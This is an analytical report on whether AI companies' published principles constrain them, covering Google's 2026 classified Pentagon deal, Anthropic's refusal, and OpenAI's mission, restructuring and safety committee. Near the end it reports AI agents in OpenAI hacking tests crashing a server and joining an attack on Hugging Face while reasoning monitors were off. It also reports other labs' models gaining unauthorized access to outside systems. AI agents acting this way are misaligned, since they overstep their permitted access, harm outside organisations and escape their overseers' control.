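These principles cannot have caused Google's withdrawal from Maven, because the company wrote them in response to the protest. They more plausibly influenced Google's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) attributes that decision to the principles. Google cited them at the time, but it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so it might have dropped out anyway.

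DeepMind and its founders separately signed a public pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the making, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, also signed.

### Google removes the exclusion

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

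Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Its 2018 list applied a similar test to other risky uses but ruled out weapons, so an employee who objected to a weapons project had only to show that it was one. Since February 2025, an employee has had to persuade managers that the project's harms are too large, and the managers can cite national security as a benefit.

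The removal suggests that the old rule had some influence, since Google would have had little reason to delete a rule that nobody expected it to follow. Changing the text was also more honest than keeping it for show while staff worked on weapons. But Google dropped the rule just as military demand for AI was growing, when keeping it would have begun to cost the company money.

Google's military work then expanded. By December 2025 the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform based on Google's Gemini chatbot and open to all defence personnel. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of about three million, for unclassified work only.

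### What Google signed in April 2026

On Monday 27 April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", they wrote in a letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a deal to allow such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

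An anonymous source told The Information that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Google had not confirmed that wording when The Next Web published *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

The contract states that Google's technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", the two uses that worry critics most: mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons that lack suitable human control. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. If the contract had used "must not", Google could at least have argued that a forbidden use was a breach.

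Google also has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models, and it agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads that commitment as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use the government wants.

The word "lawful" excludes less than it may seem to. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities are allowed to buy data from brokers and analyse it with AI. In practice, this could amount to lawful mass surveillance of Americans.

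Google told Bloomberg that the deal provides access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Managers cited this to reassure staff, because a company that receives the requests can check them for misuse. But Turner thinks Google probably installs servers inside a sealed military network, where it cannot see the requests. This is his guess, though classified systems do have to be isolated from commercial ones. If he is right, Google also cannot check the models' written reasoning for signs of deception, a safeguard its own safety framework discusses.

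The immediate danger may be smaller than the contract's wording suggests. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current language models are too slow and large to run on something like a drone. He worried more that the terms would become normal before better models arrived.

### Google's case for the deal

Hassabis argues that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail in the competition over AI. This is a serious argument, because if authoritarian states equip their armies with advanced AI and democracies do not, a company that refuses all military work may help the authoritarian states. A supporter could add that elected governments, not technology executives, should decide what an army may do.

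Turner replies that Google could accept all this and still refuse some uses. The terms he proposed allowed missile defence but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control. He also thinks Google could have signed and then lobbied Congress for legal limits. His reply works well against the claim that democracies need AI, but less well against the claim that governments should decide, since the Pentagon did not want a supplier to set any conditions.

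Google can also point to industry practice. On 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. It could also argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, which Anthropic's treatment made credible.

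The argument from industry practice is weaker than the argument from risk, because the practice was only a few months old and each company that signed made it easier for the next to call the terms standard.

Hassabis's last argument is that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner considers this plainly false, since Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans. On a more generous reading, Hassabis sees weighing benefits against harms as the real principle and the old bans as one application of it. Google apparently still turns down some work. It stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, which Turner credits to its ethics review.

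Even on the generous reading, replacing a ban with a balancing test makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Google has kept its word, because they mostly see only what the company decided. Under an "any lawful purpose" contract, Google also cannot do the balancing properly, because it does not know what the uses will be.

### Four companies and the same demand

On 9 January 2026, a Pentagon memo gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic's existing contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In late February, the Pentagon gave the company until a Friday evening to drop both prohibitions.

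| Company | Answer | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | Two contractual prohibitions | Designated a supply-chain risk |
| OpenAI | Signed in February, then promised to renegotiate parts | Apparently some binding limits on domestic surveillance, with disputed loopholes | Classified work, staff dissent and customer boycotts |
| xAI | Signed | None apparent | Classified work |
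| Google | Signed in April | Stated intentions only | Classified work, staff protest and resignations |

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. But less of OpenAI's contract is public, and Bullock warns that its unpublished parts may undermine the published assurances.

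The government punished Anthropic quickly. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) reports that President Trump announced the Pentagon would stop working with the "radical left, woke" company. The Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first claimed that contractors had to stop using Claude models even in their civilian business. He later backed down, but Turner thinks the threat had already made business customers nervous.

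Anthropic's direct loss was fairly small for a company of its size. In 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing business customers could have cost Anthropic far more, but outsiders cannot easily separate those losses from its rapid growth. The designation did not stop the company from filing to go public later in the year.

Two courts have so far reached opposite results under two different laws. Judge Lin called the Pentagon's action "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear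 its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company that can enforce its limits will look like a worse military supplier than one that cannot. Google's contract avoids that problem because its limits are unenforceable, since Google has no veto and the filters can be adjusted.

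### How much did the principles matter?

Anthropic's refusal meets three of the four checks for whether a text constrained a company. The restrictions came before the Pentagon's demand, they ruled out what the Pentagon wanted, and Anthropic gave up business by keeping them. The evidence is less clear on the fourth check, whether other causes explain the refusal. Anthropic's leaders may have held these views so strongly that they would have refused without any written restriction. They may also have expected that giving in would drive away researchers and customers, as OpenAI's deal did.

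Anthropic has not kept all of its promises. In the same week as the ultimatum, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause development. Its leaders gave up that written limit under competitive pressure but kept another despite a government threat.

Unlike Anthropic's safety policy, its military limits were in a signed contract, so the Pentagon needed the company's agreement to change them. Anthropic had to refuse or give in publicly, on a specific date. It could rewrite its safety policy by itself, just as Google could rewrite its AI principles. This fits the idea that contracts hold better than published principles, though it is only one contract.

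OpenAI is the best evidence that stating a principle is not enough to constrain a company. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, then announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Altman later apologized for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic".

Four companies are too few to separate the effect of principles from other influences, and the companies did not decide independently. Google signed two months after the government punished Anthropic, and in some respects it had more to fear than Anthropic did, because it had many government contracts and faced monopoly cases in court. Turner listed these pressures in an internal memo in March, when senior managers were assuring him that Google would never accept such terms.

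The comparison does show that refusal was possible. Google is far larger than Anthropic and could have absorbed the loss of a $200 million contract more easily, which weakens any claim that it had no choice. However, a supply-chain designation might have badly hurt its cloud business.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A contractual limit is also of little use when the supplier never learns what the customer did, and Anthropic cannot easily check how the military used its models before the break. Turner points out that even its chief executive does not know whether Claude had any part in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

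### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

The protest against the 2026 deal was smaller than the one against Maven, which drew about 4,000 signatures. More than 560 employees had signed the letter to Pichai by the time Google closed the deal, and about a thousand had signed a week later.

Some of the difference comes from what employees knew. In 2018 they objected to an existing contract, and Google could satisfy them by letting it expire, but in 2026 they had to stop a deal that most of them had not heard about. Google never told its staff that it was negotiating, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan said many were still unaware of the deal after it was signed. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

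Google had also made organizing harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, said it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that protest. She added that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. Employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign a protest letter, and their employers are less likely to worry about them leaving.

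These explanations are plausible, but they leave out the Pentagon's role as the customer. It let Google leave Project Maven in 2018, but by April 2026 it had shown that it would try to damage a company that refused. Even a protest as large as the one against Maven might have failed against that threat, so the 2026 result does not prove that staff have lost all their influence.

Turner had expected a mass protest to fail. He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few top ones, and decided that Dean alone might be enough. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act, then persuaded him to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

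The brief seems to have had some effect. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the brief had added to their concern. Eight years after the Maven protest, these officials still thought Google's employees might make the company withdraw. Their concern may have delayed the deal. It may also have made officials more determined to get terms that prevented Google from interfering, though there is no direct evidence of that.

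Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead a new body to review such contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because the final deal had no binding limits. That inference is shaky. Dean could have threatened to leave and lost the argument, since Pichai may have feared the government more than losing Dean.

Dean left Google in August. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he and several colleagues left to start a company in which Google will invest. Turner credits Dean with honouring his 2018 pledge, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

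Other employees did name the deal as their reason for leaving. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, told colleagues in May that he was a pacifist and could not work for a company willing to "proactively harm people". TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* (2026) notes that he is also a professor in Austria and does not depend on Google for money. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that by August several employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal.

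Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's contract with Israel's military and no longer believed that the company's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported that month that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

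All these people resigned after Google had signed, so their leaving could do Google some harm but could not prevent the decision. If enough researchers follow them, Google may struggle to staff its next military contract. So far, the resignations are stronger evidence that DeepMind's founding promises mattered to some of the people who joined than that they affected Google's decision.

### Trust or written rules?

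Failing to make DeepMind independent changed how Hassabis approached safety. He told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, and to keep a seat "at the table" so that he could help decide safety questions as they arose. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

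Board members can be timid or badly informed, but Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure while also owning shares in the company and working beside the people he would have to oppose. *Why I left Google DeepMind* notes that Kirsch reaches a similar conclusion in his essay "Trust Is Not Governance". Kirsch sees the Pentagon contract as the decisive test of Hassabis's approach.

Google's agreement contains no binding limit on either of the uses that employees had objected to, and its terms are among the most permissive that any of the companies is known to have accepted. This counts against Hassabis, though not conclusively, because outsiders cannot see whether he prevented worse terms.

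Turner had drafted a 25-page alternative. A seven-member body would review sensitive contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division, which sells them. The body could only advise, and could delay a deal by at most ten days. But if executives overruled it, a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that, and executives could not dissolve the body without advance notice and a list of unresolved problems.

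Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their own staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal a few weeks later.

The plan would probably not have changed the Pentagon's terms. Turner accepts that the department would have rejected his limits and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. The review body might have improved the process by making Google's leaders explain themselves to their staff before signing. But it too depended on trusting one person, the chief scientist, who would have chosen its members. Turner had designed that role with Dean in mind, and Dean left the company less than five months after their lunch.

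## Has OpenAI's mission bound OpenAI?

DeepMind's managers failed to get an independent legal structure for their lab, but OpenAI began with one. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its stated purpose and not to shareholders, so OpenAI's mission had more legal force than most companies' missions. OpenAI has since become one of the world's most valuable companies, and keeping to the mission could now cost its investors a lot of money.

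### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

A US nonprofit must describe its mission on its annual tax return, and the tax authorities can use the description to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To "advance digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", while helping the world build safe AI and sharing plans openly |
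| 2018 | Drops the part about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Cuts "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI and "responsibly deploy" safe technology |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Only "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The last change removed "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, writes in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that he noticed it while reading OpenAI's latest tax return. He concludes, in the Claims Journal copy of the essay, that OpenAI is making profits "a higher priority than the safety of its products".

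The deletion of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence than it seems. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) states that the word had appeared in every earlier filing, but OpenAI did not add it until its filing for 2022, though earlier versions mentioned "safe" AI technology. The wording without "safely" had been in OpenAI's charter since 2018. For six years the company had one mission on its website and a longer one on its tax returns. It told the public that the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

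OpenAI's previous tax return, the *Form 990* (2024) covering 2023, still described the mission as unconstrained by a need for financial return when Altman signed it on 13 November 2024. A few weeks earlier, investors had put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business with no cap on profits. The phrase had not stopped OpenAI from accepting that condition, so the tax return became more accurate when OpenAI deleted the phrase a year later.

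Ebrahim's more practical worry is that directors are hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it. But directors' legal duties come mainly from corporate charters, not tax returns, and the 2025 restructuring put a rule about safety decisions into the company's charter. Losing the phrase about financial return arguably matters more, because nothing as broad has replaced it.

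### The promise to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it, but only if the rival comes close to AGI first. OpenAI itself judges whether this has happened and whether the rival's values qualify.

The charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, does little to settle when OpenAI must assist a rival. Suppose OpenAI thinks Anthropic has a 60% chance of building AGI in that time and gives itself 70%. Anthropic meets the example, but OpenAI can reply that it expects to get there first and so has nobody to assist. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. A lab that confident in its own progress will rarely conclude that it should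 stop competing and help another lab.

The charter's promise to step aside was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but the principles that Altman published that April leave it out. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That reading goes further than the text, because Altman did not withdraw the charter. He wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Unlike the promise, this could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. But it is a prediction that names no trigger, and it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing.

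A respectable argument for retiring the promise is that putting OpenAI's staff and computers behind the leading project would give one organization control of even more of the technology. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. The 2018 charter had treated competition late in AGI development as a danger. People can reasonably change their minds about this, but Altman said he would be open about such changes, and he has not explained whether the promise still applies.

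No public evidence shows that the promise has ever changed a decision at OpenAI.

### Five decisions

The table applies the four checks to decisions in which the mission might have mattered. The last column separates the effect of OpenAI's legal structure from the effect of its stated mission.

| Decision | Text came first | Text ruled out the alternative | OpenAI gave something up | Other causes not enough | Role of the legal structure |
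|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping investors' profits, 2019 | Yes | No | Probably | Unclear | Turned an aim into a contract |
| Dismissing Altman, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, for five days | No | Gave the board the power to do it |
| Pledging computing power to alignment, 2023 | Yes | No | Apparently less than promised | Unclear | None |
| Keeping nonprofit control, 2025 | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No | Decisive |
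| Delaying two models, by May 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Some time | Unclear | Gave a committee the power to do it |

### Limits on what investors could earn

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money for computing power. OpenAI capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Ebrahim puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion. Under that cap, if the investment eventually earned $150 billion, Microsoft would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $50 billion, which Microsoft would have kept if it held ordinary shares.

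OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that without a cap on investors' returns, the company might try to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The cap is an unusually direct attempt to turn a mission into a financial rule. It may have put off some investors, but the mission did not require this particular rule, and the company could take many risks before investors reached the cap of a hundred times their money.

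A second limit was that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, which would keep AGI out of an investor's hands. The two companies later loosened this limit. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 deal, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until AGI was verified or until 2030, whichever came first. Willison (2026) noted that the AGI clause appeared to have ended on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles.

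The 2025 restructuring also removed the profit cap. Both limits were contracts, so OpenAI could not drop them as easily as it could edit a web page. But it could change them with its investors' agreement, and they had good reason to agree to changes that would raise their returns.

### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to gentic.news's summary of a New Yorker article, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, had compiled a dossier of evidence beforehand. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and no vote on the decision.

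OpenAI's structure worked as designed when the board removed Altman as chief executive, but only for about a weekend. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back as chief executive within five days of his removal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Both sides appealed to the mission. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of undermining it and of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The charter can be read that way, because in it OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if it helps others succeed. But nobody could tell from the phrase "benefits all of humanity" whether humanity was better off with or without Altman in charge.

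It is also doubtful that the mission caused the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety and trust are hard to separate, because directors cannot oversee safety without reliable information about it. Still, a board might dismiss a chief executive it believed was misleading it, whatever the company's mission.

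The episode complicates the idea that researchers who join a lab for its principles will hold it to them. OpenAI's staff used their power to reverse the board's decision and bring back the chief executive. Many probably believed he served the mission better than the board did. They also had money at stake, because the company was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

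### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was easier to check than a promise without a number, but it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2%. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule and did not promise to publish how much the researchers used, so it could fall behind for years without clearly breaking its word.

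Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it the promised share. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. Other OpenAI researchers may have used some of the missing computing power for alignment, but the company has not published figures showing whether they did.

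OpenAI later closed other teams too. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that grades the company on its duties under the restructuring agreement, lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness as closed. It presents all four closures as happening after the restructuring, but OpenAI had closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness the year before.

A company can close a safety team and continue its work by moving the specialists into the groups that build its models. But a separate team has a leader who can ask for resources and complain publicly if the company doesn't provide them, as Leike did. After OpenAI spread the work across other groups, outsiders had more trouble telling whether anyone was still doing it.

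### How the nonprofit kept control

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, objected. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

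In 2025, OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring to go ahead that October in return for commitments.

OpenAI's negotiation with the attorneys general over nonprofit oversight is the clearest case in which its mission affected a major decision, but the mission needed legal backing. The mission alone did not stop OpenAI from proposing to end that oversight. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company with the same mission statement, the attorneys general would have had no charitable assets to protect. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation without any comparable negotiation.

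The mission's wording did influence what the officials asked for. They could demand special treatment for safety partly because OpenAI had described its charitable purpose in terms of AGI and humanity. If its stated purpose had been simply "to advance computer science", the same officials would have had less reason to ask for a committee that can stop a product.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The main text is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025. It creates fairly specific duties but leaves OpenAI some important choices.

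| Duty | What OpenAI can still decide |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Whether the Foundation keeps the special shares that carry this power |
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Which issues count, since the agreement does not define them |
| The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Whether to change the committee's authority, after notifying the attorney general |
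| A majority of the company's directors are independent | Who counts as independent, which the company's own board determines |
| The company publishes its charter and an annual report on its progress | Most of what goes into the report |

The Foundation holds 26% of the company by value, but it controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which lets it choose every director regardless of its stake. News coverage often confused ownership with control. Both Ebrahim and Gioino, for example, describe the Foundation as having given up about three-quarters of its control because it holds only 26%.

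Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, had a better objection. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of the business was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, but it was reversed within days, so it mostly supports his point.

The rule on safety decisions goes further than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which lets directors balance the public benefit against profit. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost $2 billion in revenue. OpenAI's directors may not consider that loss if the delay is a safety decision, but they may if it is a decision about marketing or timing. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on who classifies the decision, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

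A director who ignores profit may still favour a quick release, because the mission is to benefit humanity and a new model might help doctors or teachers now. Barring directors from considering profit removes one reason to hurry, but it does not specify how to weigh a release's benefits against its dangers.

The safety committee has the most direct power. The agreement gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including in developing models. It can halt a release even if the release would meet OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company and the Foundation had to put this right into a contract and give the attorney general a copy, but the public has not seen the contract. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, though he may attend the company's board meetings.

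Bartlett, an outside expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". He thought the big unknown was how much the two boards would overlap. If the same people sit on both, the Foundation's directors would mostly oversee themselves.

OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. These terms make the agreement much harder to abandon than a safety framework. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it approves a change to the company's mission or gives up control. The notice gives officials time to object or go to court, but the agreement does not give them a veto.

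The agreement also affects the charter's promise to assist a rival. Delaware's conditions require OpenAI to use the charter's principles to carry out its mission, and the California text requires it to publish the charter. Yet OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda named Altman's five new principles as the guide to its work. The agreement may be one reason the charter is still online, though publishing it falls far short of preparing to assist a rival.

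### What Musk's suit decided

Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and others had betrayed a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a business for private gain. He also ran a competitor, xAI, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. In May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. OpenAI won, but the court did not decide whether the company had kept to its mission, so the result should not count as evidence either way.

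Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no pushback from the company. His testimony is the best public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit has restrained the business since 2023. But nobody has published which models he meant, how long the delays were or what prompted them. The committee also existed before the restructuring, so the 2025 agreement may have had little to do with the delays.

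Less reassuringly, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the oversight role OpenAI had agreed to. Taylor was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole job.

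### The first year under the agreement

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It rated five compliant and eight presumed compliant, which usually meant that outsiders could not check. It rated three potentially noncompliant and the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. This is a fairly restrained assessment from a group that had opposed the restructuring.

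One unfinished item was the appointment of a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, so he can question the company's technical claims in a way most directors cannot.

*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement but dismisses it as the bare minimum, made at the last minute, although it came about six weeks before the deadline. The site's stronger criticism is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, can ask awkward questions, but the nine can outvote them.

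The report card also raises financial conflicts, citing court filings that put Altman's stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

The Foundation has its own financial conflict, which more independent directors would not remove. Its stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, pays for its work on disease and AI resilience. A director with no personal investment could still hesitate to stop a profitable model because the Foundation would have less to give away. The agreement forbids the company's directors to consider stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, on safety questions, but they could still be tempted to.

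The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the agreement's hardest test so far. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. During the tests involved, OpenAI was not running the monitors it uses to check the models' reasoning.

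*Not For Private Gain* argues that the attack was foreseeable and may show that the company was not putting the mission first in its safety decisions. The evidence shows poor judgement, but not why staff let the tests continue. They may have been in a hurry to release a product, or they may have misunderstood what they were seeing. Only hurrying to release a product would suggest a breach of the rule against considering profit.

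OpenAI has said that the safety committee would oversee the investigation of the attack. It has not revealed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in June. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. It is also unknown whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon or had any part in the research pauses of August and September.

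California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November under state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

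OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But OpenAI, unlike either company, had agreed with two states that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety.

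## Can a court or regulator enforce a company's stated mission?

Delaware and California could bargain with OpenAI over its mission because a charity controlled the company. Most AI companies are not controlled by a charity, so anyone who wants to hold them to their principles has to use other laws. Neither the Google engineers' suit over "don't be evil" nor Musk's suit against OpenAI produced a ruling on whether the company had kept its word. Courts rarely enforce a mission itself, but are much more willing to act when a company misstates a fact or breaks a rule that a statute required it to write.

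| Route | Who can sue | What they must show | How a vague mission fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Investors and the securities regulator | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors | Badly |
| US consumer law | Federal and state officials, sometimes private groups | A claim likely to mislead customers, or another unfair or unlawful practice | Badly, unless it implies something specific about a product |
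| Delaware corporate law | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit | It creates a duty, but courts defer to directors |
| California and New York safety laws | The state's attorney general | A company broke or misdescribed its safety framework, or failed to report | It has little effect, because the duties concern the framework |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the duties on general-purpose models | It has little effect, for the same reason |

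### Investors and puffery

An investor who sues for securities fraud in the United States must have bought or sold shares in reliance on a material misstatement, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That Courts Must Consider All Evidence*. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would have cared about it. The investor must also prove that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused a loss. Judges dismiss many claims because the statement was puffery, too vague for anyone to rely on.

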